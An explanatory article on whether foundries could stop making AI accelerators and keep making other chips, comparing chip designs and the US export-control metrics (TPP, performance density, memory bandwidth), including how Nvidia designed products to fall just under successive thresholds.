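# Can chip foundries refuse AI accelerators and keep making other chips?

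## What do leading-edge fabs make, and how does an AI accelerator differ from a phone, car or server chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic used in artificial intelligence and sold for data centres. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, and developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of such chips at once. Several proposals to pause or slow AI would stop the production of new accelerators, because few companies can make them. But the same factories also make the processors in phones, laptops, cars and ordinary servers. A freeze could leave the rest of the industry largely unaffected only if the factories' operators, or an inspector, can recognise accelerators and turn them away. Otherwise, it would have to stop production of many other chips too.

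A fab is a factory that makes chips. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips designed by other companies. The largest by far is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which has never sold a chip under its own name. According to its annual report, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much hardware AI uses, estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below. Those processes are the leading edge as of 2026, and the newest is the 2-nanometre generation, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2025. (The nanometre figures are names for generations and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.) Here, "general-purpose chip" means any advanced processor other than an AI accelerator, whether it goes into a phone, a car, a PC, a gaming card or a server.

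### From a design to a finished chip

Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm design chips for phones, while Nvidia designs accelerators and gaming cards. The designer knows what each circuit does, which software will run on it and which customers want it, but much of that knowledge doesn't reach the foundry with the order. Some designers also work with partners. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's in-house designers on the Trainium accelerator. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon both rely on outside partners for manufacturing and packaging. The foundry's order may therefore come from a firm that will never run the chip.

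Designers have to follow rules that the foundry sets. For each process, TSMC supplies a design kit that describes what its machines can print and how the transistors will behave. TSMC and its partners also offer a library of ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory arrays and interfaces. TSMC counted around 93,000 titles in this library by 2025, and designers of phone chips and accelerators can use the same ones. Once software has checked the finished layout against the foundry's rules, the designer sends the foundry a design file, a step called tape-out. The file gives the geometry of every shape on every layer of the chip. It doesn't describe the product or include any software, though an engineer might be able to infer something from the shapes.

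The foundry uses the design file to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. A lithography tool projects that pattern onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and repeats the exposure until the pattern covers the disc. Other machines turn the pattern into transistors and wiring, and the process repeats for the next layer. A saw later cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies, one for each copy of the pattern. The same tools print every product on a given process, and the mask set determines which product is made. A foundry that wanted to refuse one design and keep the line running could decline to make the masks for that design.

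Finished wafers are electrically tested and then cut into dies. For Nvidia's data-centre chips, Epoch AI estimates that this stage takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight more. On advanced processes, typically between 50 and 85 per cent of dies work. The share falls as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

Accelerators and phone processors are made in much the same way until they are packaged. For advanced phones, TSMC combines the processor and ordinary memory, known as DRAM, in one compact package. For accelerators it uses CoWoS, its main form of advanced packaging, which places one or more processor dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects them all through a base of very fine wiring. HBM is a kind of DRAM built in layers, and it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The packager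 is therefore the first company to handle the processor dies and the HBM together, and it can count the stacks. For accelerators that company is usually TSMC, although outside firms known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) also package and test chips.

After packaging, chips go onto boards and into servers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Their staff handle a working device, so they can check its memory, test its links and measure its speed, but only weeks after the wafers have left the fab. This complicates a freeze, because the foundry has the most power to stop a chip but works mainly from its geometry, while the firms that could easily identify the chip receive it later.

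### What shares the 3 to 5 nanometre lines

High-performance computing brought in 58 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, smartphones 29 per cent and cars 5 per cent. The 58 per cent includes more than AI, because TSMC also counts chips for PCs, tablets, games consoles, servers and mobile base stations as high-performance computing. heise online's *Chip manufacturing* says the category covers every processor, graphics chip and accelerator from the notebook class upwards.

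TSMC's customers have used its advanced processes for AI accelerators, PC processors, consumer graphics chips, server processors, fast networking chips and field-programmable gate arrays, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The 3-nanometre process (N3), its improved versions N3E and N3P, and N5P from the 5-nanometre family all serve both phones and high-performance computing.

Cars need leading-edge chips for driver assistance and dashboard systems, but they adopt each new process a few years later. TSMC qualifies special versions of its processes for them. It reports that the first products on N5A, the automotive version of its 5-nanometre process, went into volume production in 2025. N3A, derived from the 3-nanometre process N3E, reached customers at the end of that year. A halt on 3-nanometre production would therefore affect the next generation of driving computers just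 as they arrive.

AI accelerators use fewer leading-edge wafers than other chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. Heise online likewise presumes that the largest customers for that process are Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek. In 2025, Nvidia's accelerators still used the 5-nanometre family of processes. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that its newest accelerator, Rubin, has moved to N3P, a 3-nanometre process, so accelerators and phone chips now compete more directly for the same production lines.

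The choice of process does not identify an accelerator either. Nvidia's current gaming chips use a process called 4N, and its accelerators of the same generation use 4NP, which is a further tuning of 4N according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*. TSMC sells variants for high-performance computing, N4X and N3X, that allow the highest clock speeds, but fast PC and server processors benefit from clock speed at least as much as accelerators do.

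### What makes an accelerator good at AI

Computationally, a neural network is a long series of matrix multiplications. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, which are values the network learned in training. To get one output number, the chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call this pair of steps a multiply-accumulate, and a large model needs trillions of them to process a short passage of text. The steps are simple and mostly independent of one another, so designers can make a chip faster by building many small multiply-accumulate units that run side by side.

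A CPU, the central processor of a PC or server, has a modest number of complex cores, each of which can work quickly through a sequence of unpredictable instructions. Nvidia's Vera server CPU has 88 of them, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores, because an image's pixels can be processed in parallel. Accelerators like Nvidia's developed from GPUs and add tensor cores, each of which multiplies small matrices in a single operation. Rubin has 896 of these. Each can multiply and add up twice as many terms per clock cycle as a tensor core in the previous generation, Blackwell, so a calculation that took four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin.

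Another gain comes from using shorter numbers. Scientific software usually stores a number in 32 or 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate much cruder values, and a multiplier for 4-bit numbers takes up a small fraction of the silicon that a 32-bit one needs. The effect on speed is large. Nvidia publishes throughput for an installation of 40,000 Rubin chips, and dividing by 40,000 gives the figures for one. In TF32, a format that software stores in 32 bits, a chip manages 2 petaflops, or two million billion operations a second. With 16-bit numbers it manages 4 petaflops, with 8-bit numbers 17.5, and with 4-bit numbers 35 in training and 50 in inference, the running of a finished model. From top to bottom of that range the same chip speeds up 25 times. A quoted speed therefore means little without the number format beside it. (US export rules correct for this by multiplying trillions of operations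 per second by the bit length, which gives total processing performance, or TPP; dividing that by die area gives performance density.)

Accelerators differ most from other chips in how they supply data to their arithmetic units, which sit idle if the data arrives late. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the relevant weights from memory again, because the full set is far too big to stay on the die. Nvidia describes this generation phase as fundamentally limited by the memory system.

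A rough calculation from Rubin's figures shows how tight the limit is. At its peak, the chip performs 50 petaflops in 4-bit numbers and its memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, so it can do about 2,270 operations for every byte that arrives. One byte holds two 4-bit weights, and producing the next token for a single user takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Each byte therefore needs only four operations, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

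Operators reduce this problem by handling many requests together, so that each weight fetched from memory serves all of them. By the same arithmetic, it would take some 570 simultaneous requests to keep Rubin's tensor cores fully busy. In practice, the gain is limited by the KV cache, the stored context of each conversation, which takes up memory and must be read separately for each user. Training and reading a long prompt use the hardware more efficiently, because the chip processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight for all of them. For text generation, though, memory bandwidth often matters more than headline computing speed.

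HBM achieves high bandwidth by using many more data wires than other memory. The gaming card RTX 5090 has a 512-bit connection to its memory, in effect 512 data wires, each carrying 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1.8 terabytes a second. Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks with 2,048 data wires each, or more than 16,000 in all. Each wire carries only about 11 gigabits a second, but the total bandwidth is twelve times the gaming card's. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many connections, so HBM has to sit beside the processor in the same package, which is why accelerators need something like CoWoS.

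A small language model's weights might fill 4 gigabytes. If the chip must read all of them for each token, Rubin's memory allows at most 5,500 tokens a second for one user, and the gaming card's allows about 450. A phone with a typical 64-bit connection at 9.6 gigabits a second per wire gets 77 gigabytes a second from its memory, enough for 19 tokens a second.

Large models do not fit on one chip. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of HBM could hold at most 576 billion weights at 4 bits each, even if it stored nothing else, and Nvidia designs its systems for models with several trillion. Many chips must therefore share the work and constantly exchange intermediate results, so accelerators have fast links that let them work more like a single computer. Rubin's link to other accelerators, NVLink, moves 3,600 gigabytes a second, fourteen times as much as its PCI Express port, the standard connection between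 a PC and its graphics card.

Accelerators also differ in size. Data moves faster and with less energy inside a die than between dies, so designers make accelerator dies as large as they can. The maximum is the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography tool can expose at once, which is about 858 square millimetres on current machines. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, according to the encyclopedia article *Blackwell (microarchitecture)*. To get past the limit, Nvidia built its Blackwell accelerators from two dies of the maximum size, joined by a link of 10 terabytes a second so that software can treat them as a single GPU. Rubin uses the same arrangement, with 144 gigabytes of HBM attached to each of its two compute dies, plus two smaller dies for input and output, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*.

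### Five kinds of chip side by side

The table compares Rubin with four general-purpose chips. The RTX 5090 represents gaming cards. It came out in 2025 and is still Nvidia's top model, and its successor may not appear before 2028, according to a leak reported in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026). The 5090's die area and transistor count come from Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. Vera is the server CPU that Nvidia pairs with Rubin. The last two rows each describe a class of product, since driving computers and phone processors come from many designers.

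| Chip | Process | Die and transistors | Memory and bandwidth | Links to other chips | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator: Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P (3 nm family) | Two compute dies near the reticle limit; 336 billion transistors | 288 GB of HBM4; 22 TB/s | NVLink, 3,600 GB/s; CPU link, 1,800 GB/s; PCI Express, 256 GB/s | Nvidia; Digital Citizen |
| Gaming GPU: Nvidia RTX 5090 | TSMC 4N (5 nm family) | One die of 750 mm²; 92.2 billion transistors | 32 GB of GDDR7 graphics memory; 1.8 TB/s | PCI Express only | Chips and Cheese; HWCooling |
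| Server CPU: Nvidia Vera | TSMC offers 2 to 7 nm for server processors | 88 Arm cores | Low-power DRAM | 1,800 GB/s to the accelerator | Wccftech; Nvidia; TSMC |
| Driving computer | TSMC N5A; N3A to follow | CPU, graphics and AI units, often on one die | Conventional DRAM | Mostly to cameras, sensors and the car's network | TSMC |
| Premium phone processor | TSMC 5, 4, 3 and 2 nm families | CPU, graphics and AI units on one die | DRAM in the same package; about 0.08 TB/s | None for joining processors | TSMC; TSMC |

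Anyone testing the chips in the top and bottom rows could tell them apart, because their memory bandwidth alone differs by a factor of nearly 300. The gaming card is harder to distinguish from an AI accelerator. It has a little over a quarter of Rubin's transistors, but its single die is almost as large as lithography permits and far larger than the die of any phone or laptop processor.

### No single feature marks an accelerator

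None of the features described above is found only in accelerators, so a foundry that refused every chip with one of them would also refuse other kinds of chips.

Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, are the clearest example. Nvidia's annual report describes one "unified underlying architecture" across data centres, gaming, professional graphics and cars, and every RTX graphics chip has tensor cores. The RTX 5090 gaming card has 680 active tensor cores, out of 768 on the full version of its die, and Rubin has 896. The cores differ in design, so the counts are a poor guide to relative speed, but an inspector who stopped every chip with tensor cores would stop the gaming card too. Games now depend on these cores because the card renders only part of the image in the usual way, and neural networks fill in the rest, including whole frames.

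Chips outside the data centre also use low-precision arithmetic. The gaming chips handle 4-bit numbers and include the same 8-bit "Transformer Engine" that Nvidia built for its Blackwell accelerators, which is circuitry for the kind of neural network behind language models. Phone and laptop processors have smaller AI units, usually called neural processing units, that sharpen photographs, recognise speech and run small language models on the device. TSMC expects more such features to help sustain demand for advanced phone chips. Running neural networks is nearly the whole purpose of a driving computer, since they interpret what the cameras see.

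AI accelerators also overlap with other chips in die size and link speed. The gaming die fills 87 per cent of the area that a lithography tool can print in one exposure. Vera, a CPU, exchanges data with Rubin at 1,800 gigabytes a second, half the speed of the links between Rubin chips.

HBM is the feature that comes closest to identifying a chip as an AI accelerator, and accelerators used most of the world's supply in 2025. But this reflects current practice, which is changing. TSMC is developing a way to bond whole wafers of memory to wafers of logic, and expects it to suit phone and cryptocurrency-mining chips as well as AI chips and data centres. It is also preparing a version of CoWoS for high-end network switches. As these methods spread, more products other than accelerators will have complex packaging and memory stacked close to the processor.

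An accelerator differs from other chips in having all of these features at once and in quantity. The RTX 5090 has the matrix units, the short number formats and the big die, but it has a twelfth of Rubin's memory bandwidth and no fast link to other cards. Vera has the fast link but none of the huge arrays of multipliers. A phone processor has nearly all of the features, but in small amounts. Circuits that an accelerator doesn't need can also help tell the chips apart. The gaming die has 192 units for tracing rays of light, and others for textures and for driving a display.

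Nvidia also sells the same gaming die in the RTX PRO 6000, a card for professional workstations, with slightly more of the die switched on and 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. It markets this professional line partly for generative AI and describes the line's tensor cores as the same technology it uses in data centres. TSMC prints one die for both products, and Nvidia decides later which product each die goes into, so inspecting the masks or the wafer could not reveal it.

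### Three breadths of freeze

AI accelerators differ from other chips in the amount and combination of their features, so any ban has to draw a line somewhere along a scale, and the options differ in how many other chips they cover. A narrow freeze bans only the manufacture of AI accelerators, so phone, car, PC, gaming and server chips stay in production. A size-based freeze bans every chip above a set size, transistor count or performance, whatever its purpose, and could also cover the largest gaming and server chips. A full leading-edge halt stops all production on the most advanced processes, including processors for new phones.

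## Can a performance threshold separate the two kinds of chip?

The United States already uses a performance threshold for AI chips. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has required a licence to ship fast AI chips to China. It defines those chips by numbers that an engineer can work out largely from a data sheet. A freeze would restrict manufacture rather than exports, but this is the obvious definition to borrow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with limits on AI, uses the American definition but warns that it may stop working as chips change.

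### How the measure works

The wording of the control, an entry called 3A090 on the US list of restricted goods, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the chip can perform per second. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An engineer can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the inputs. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

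TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, which cancels most of the speed gained from using shorter numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that halving the bit length usually doubles a GPU's speed, which leaves TPP unchanged. Nvidia's B300 accelerator is an exception, because it does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. When the values differ, the Bureau uses the highest.

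The formula isn't specific to AI. A processor for weather models that did 75 trillion 64-bit operations a second would also have a TPP of 4,800. TPP covers every processing unit on the chip and is a theoretical peak that real programs may never reach.

With a feature called sparsity, recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the arithmetic if at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled speed that results. The Bureau counts only "dense" speed, with no skipping, so many headline figures on data sheets must be halved before they go into the formula.

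The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is the total, in square millimetres, of all logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which foundries have used since the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore can't lower the chip's calculated performance density by adding a cheap die from an older process to the package.

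Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200 as 15,832, which is 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second multiplied by 16. Its predecessor, the H100, uses the same processor die at the same arithmetic speed, so it has the same TPP. Dividing that by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

### The limits now in force

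Entry 3A090 has an upper and a lower band, and a chip can fall into either in two ways.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

One large exemption covers any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Neither band applies to such a chip, whatever its density. A gaming or car chip therefore only has to stay below that TPP, while a data-centre chip must also meet the density limits.

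Under this exemption, the same die can fall into the upper band in one product and be exempt in another. Nvidia's L4, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list among its data-centre GPUs, uses the same die as the RTX 4070 gaming card. Based on Nvidia's specifications, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, and the RTX 4070 has about 1,860 and 6.3. Both exceed 1,600 and 5.92, but only the RTX 4070 is exempt, because Nvidia sells it for games and the L4 for servers.

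The limits have stayed the same through several changes to the surrounding rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends licensing to more countries and to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list new values for 3A090 among the rule's main changes. The Bureau now also uses TPP as a running total for data centres. It requires a licence once a site, or a group of linked sites, provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 86 Rubins.

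### How Nvidia designed around each version

The original control, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered only chips that both scored 4,800 or more on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition had a reasonable basis, since slow links make a chip less useful for training large models. It also left gaming cards uncontrolled, because they have fast arithmetic but no fast links.

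The limits were just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator of 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version with the links cut to 400. It then did the same to the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes a second, to make the H800. Neither change slowed the chips' matrix arithmetic. Nvidia could ship the H800 without a licence even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

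A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that chips not covered by the control could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau dropped link speed as a condition and introduced the bands in the table above. (It told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed parameter, but the new limits don't include it, and the National Law Review lists it as removed.) The A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their arithmetic speed alone.

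The Bureau also replaced the old score, which multiplied bit length by trillions of "operations". Companies had complained that the word had no settled meaning in the rule or the industry. Another commenter pointed out that a programmable chip has no inherent speed until someone configures it. The Bureau considered writing a practical manual but simplified the formula instead. When asked about chips for routers and switches, it answered that it had never meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, so even a numerical rule has depended partly on what a product is for.

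Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, has the H100's die with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off, leaving 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 2,370 and its density is 2.9. The lower band starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a lower TPP, so the H20 falls just under both thresholds. Its large die keeps the density below 3.2. If the die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres with the same TPP, the H20 would have needed a licence. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second that it had withheld from the H800.

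Nvidia did the same with its gaming cards. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,290, which is above the limit even for chips not meant for data centres. The 2023 rule gave exporters of such cards an easier route, in which they could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for objections. Nvidia still released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,700. In 2025 it followed the RTX 5090 with the 5090 D, which has a TPP of 4,750 based on its advertised AI speed.

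In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in writing that the H20 would need a licence after all, but left the limits in 3A090 unchanged. According to Nvidia, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. After two and a half years of redesigns, officials had brought back link speed, a criterion they had earlier dropped, and added memory bandwidth.

### Ten chips measured against the limits

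The table below applies the formulas to ten chips. The speeds are dense figures taken from the manufacturers' specifications or calculated from them by simple arithmetic. The die areas of the Apple and Intel chips are third-party estimates.

| Chip | Dense speed, trillion operations a second | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
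| Nvidia Rubin, accelerator | 17,500 (8-bit) | 140,000 | About 1,700 | About 80 | 22,000 | Upper band |
| Nvidia H100, accelerator | 989 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Upper band |
| Nvidia H20, accelerator | 296 (8-bit) | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside both bands |
| RTX 5090, gaming | 838 (8-bit) | 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 | 1,790 | Upper band |
| RTX 4090, gaming | 661 (8-bit) | 5,290 | 609 | 8.7 | 1,010 | Upper band |
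| RTX 4090 D, gaming | 588 (8-bit) | 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | 1,010 | Exempt |
| RTX 5070, mid-range gaming | 247 (8-bit) | 1,980 | 263 | 7.5 | 670 | Exempt |
| Nvidia Thor, driving computer | About 1,000 (4-bit) | About 4,000 | Not public | Unknown | 270 | Exempt |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, server CPU | 524 (8-bit) | 4,190 | About 2,280 | 1.8 | 845 | Lower band, if the formula applies |
| Apple A18 Pro, phone | 35 (8-bit) | 280 | About 105 | 2.7 | 60 | Outside both bands |

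Apple advertises 35 trillion operations a second for the phone's AI unit but doesn't give the number format, so the figure in the table is based on an assumed 8-bit format. The phone's graphics cores would add a little to the total.

Nvidia quotes 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Thor, its car chip. Its specifications for the robotics version give nearly the same number and mark it as sparse, so the table uses half. The full figure would give a TPP of 8,000 and put Thor over the line. Even at 4,000, Thor probably falls outside the bands because of the exemption for chips not meant for data centres. Its die would have to be larger than about 675 square millimetres, bigger than the RTX 4090's, to bring the density below 5.92.

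The Xeon is an ordinary 128-core server processor whose cores have instructions for multiplying small matrices. Each core can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, which at the base speed of 2 gigahertz gives the figure in the table. If all the cores ran at 2.3 gigahertz, the TPP would pass 4,800, and Intel lists higher speeds for short bursts. Because Intel sells the chip for data centres, the exemption doesn't cover it. The Bureau's examples for 3A090 are graphics processors, TPUs, neural processors and several other types, but not CPUs. The entry introduces these examples with the word "includes", so the list may not be complete. Taken literally, the formula would put a chip that mostly runs databases and websites in the same class as some AI accelerators.

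### Where to put the line

Density alone clearly can't separate the two kinds of chip. The H20 has a density of 2.9 and the phone chip 2.7, so a new phone chip with 10 per cent more speed on the same area would overtake the H20. A mid-range gaming card has more than twice the density of either. Density depends on how much of the die is used for matrix arithmetic and how fast that part runs. A small phone chip with a good AI unit can therefore score about as high as a very large accelerator with most of its multipliers disabled.

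At first sight, total performance separates the two kinds of chip better. If we leave out the H20, there is a wide gap between the RTX 5090 at 6,700 and the H100 at 15,800, and current accelerators are far above that. A freeze with a limit of 10,000 would stop production of the H100, the B300 and Rubin but allow every phone, car, gaming and server chip in the table. This limit separates the two groups much more cleanly than the export limit of 4,800.

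But the gap is empty only because nobody has yet had a reason to fill it. Under a limit of 10,000, a company could design an accelerator with a TPP of 9,900 and generous memory, and sell it legally in large numbers. Nvidia has already done this twice with export limits. To stop the H20, the limit would have to be 2,370 or lower, and five of the seven general-purpose chips in the table are above that, including a car's driving computer and a server CPU.

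The Bureau uses density because, with a limit on total performance alone, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each under the limit. Cutting an H100 into four equal parts, for example, would make four chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each, below 4,800. But each part would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and all four would fall into the upper band.

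This protection doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, where chips are exempt from the control at any density. If an H100 were divided into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and be exempt. Without this floor, a density limit would cover small, efficient chips such as phone processors as they improve. Ten small chips also work less well than one large one, though how well many permitted chips can replace a few banned ones is a separate question.

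The export rule still relies heavily on its test of purpose. Without that test, the RTX 5070, an ordinary gaming card, would fall into the upper band. But the result depends on how a company describes its product. That may work for exports, where the seller, buyer and destination are all known and a false statement is an offence. A foundry, though, would have to apply the same test to an order from a designer with every reason to call its chip a gaming processor.

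*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 study of restrictions built into chips, gives three options for consumer chips that reach the thresholds: exempt them, register and oversee them, or ban their sale. It says some may well reach them, because Nvidia's top gaming chips were not dramatically weaker for AI than its top data-centre chips. It still describes an exemption as workable, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably soon detect any large-scale use by states or major companies, and because recalling the consumer chips already in circulation would be impractical. The comparison between gaming and data-centre chips has quickly become outdated, as Nvidia's Rubin data-centre chip has at least twenty times the TPP of its RTX 5090 gaming chip.

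### Memory bandwidth as a second test

The H20 resembles a phone chip in density and a modest gaming card in total performance, but it has the memory bandwidth of an AI accelerator. It moves 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100 and over twice as much as the fastest gaming card in the table. The phone chip moves about 60.

TPP does not measure memory speed. The post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20, which is roughly the ratio of their TPPs (6.7). But the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast. Since memory speed usually limits how quickly a model can generate text for each user, the H20 is a much closer substitute for that work than its TPP suggests. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP because Nvidia changed only the memory.

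In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added memory bandwidth to its published criteria. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials previously presumed they would refuse these applications. The rule changes only how the Bureau reviews applications for chips above the 3A090 limits, not the limits themselves.

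The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, according to Introl. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that changes of this kind would shrink the performance gap between controlled and freely exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Dividing the B300's TPP of 56,000 by the H20's TPP gives the first ratio, and dividing it by the H200's gives the second.

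The Bureau's new measure, total DRAM bandwidth, covers memory inside the package, such as HBM, and memory outside it, such as the chips on a gaming card. Memory that the processor reaches through its links to other devices must count as either DRAM bandwidth or link bandwidth, so a designer can't exclude it by moving it. According to the think tank IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Bureau included memory because higher bandwidth allows developers to train larger models and use each chip more efficiently.

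A freeze could combine the two measures differently from the export rule, by banning any chip with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 gigabytes a second. This would ban Rubin, the H100 and the H20 and allow the seven other chips in the table, without any test of marketing or purpose. To get under the limit, a designer would have to reduce either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, and an AI accelerator needs both.

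This rule would have weak points too. The RTX 5090's bandwidth is only about 10 per cent below the threshold, so a future gaming card could easily cross it. Some accelerators also don't use DRAM for their working memory. Groq's first inference chip stores model weights in memory on the die, and large models run across hundreds of chips. It has a TPP of about 6,000 and, by this definition, no DRAM bandwidth. A freeze would need a separate total-performance limit for such designs, set above the performance of the best gaming cards.

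Combined limits can also single out individual products. A US tariff of January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The H200 falls within both ranges. A second set of limits, drawn for the MI325X, covers TPPs from just above 20,800 to 21,100. This range is so narrow that Introl's rounded figure of 20,800 would leave the chip outside it, while AMD's own specification, which works out at about 20,900, puts it inside. Such limits identify existing products precisely, but a chipmaker can avoid them by giving its next chip a TPP or memory bandwidth above or below the range.

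### A fixed limit covers more ordinary chips each year

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years on average, or increased tenfold in less than five years. When the Bureau first set the threshold at 4,800, only the most powerful accelerators reached it. Rubin now reaches about thirty times that level. The threshold still works for banning accelerators, since they remain above it, but other chips are approaching it too.

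The TPP of gaming cards rises more slowly. The RTX 5090 came out a little over two years after the RTX 4090 and has 27 per cent more TPP. The next card down in the current range, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, and at that rate its successors would pass 4,800 in about two generations. A successor to Thor would need to be only a fifth faster to reach 4,800. Phone chips are much further below that level. If their AI units improved as fast as data-centre GPUs, which is probably too generous an assumption, phone chips would reach a TPP of 1,600 in about three and a half years and 4,800 in about six.

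The Bureau expected this and wrote in 2023 that it might have to re-evaluate numerical limits over time. It added the exemption for chips not meant for data centres so that the controls would not cover more and more of them. It also asked companies how to define that boundary more precisely.

Raising the limit regularly makes sense for export controls, which aim to keep a rival some distance behind a moving frontier. But a freeze aims to hold down the total amount of AI computing power, and a chip with the H100's performance is just as useful for AI whether its maker calls it an accelerator or a gaming card. If the top gaming card's TPP kept growing by 27 per cent per generation, it would match the H100's in about eight years. Regulators who kept raising the limit to spare gaming cards would by then be allowing chips as fast as some of those they had banned.

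A limit on memory bandwidth might stay useful for longer, since Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that bandwidth in data-centre GPUs doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years. But bandwidth grows less steadily in gaming GPUs. It rose by 78 per cent from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, much more than TPP did.

### Rating the die or the product

All these figures describe finished products, and the same die can end up in products with very different figures. The H100, H800 and H20 share one die. Nvidia makes them different after the wafers leave the fab, by disabling circuits or limiting their speed. The RTX 4090 and 4090 D also share a die.

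This matters little for exports, because an inspector can examine the goods before they ship. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to China and confirm the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the link speed and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

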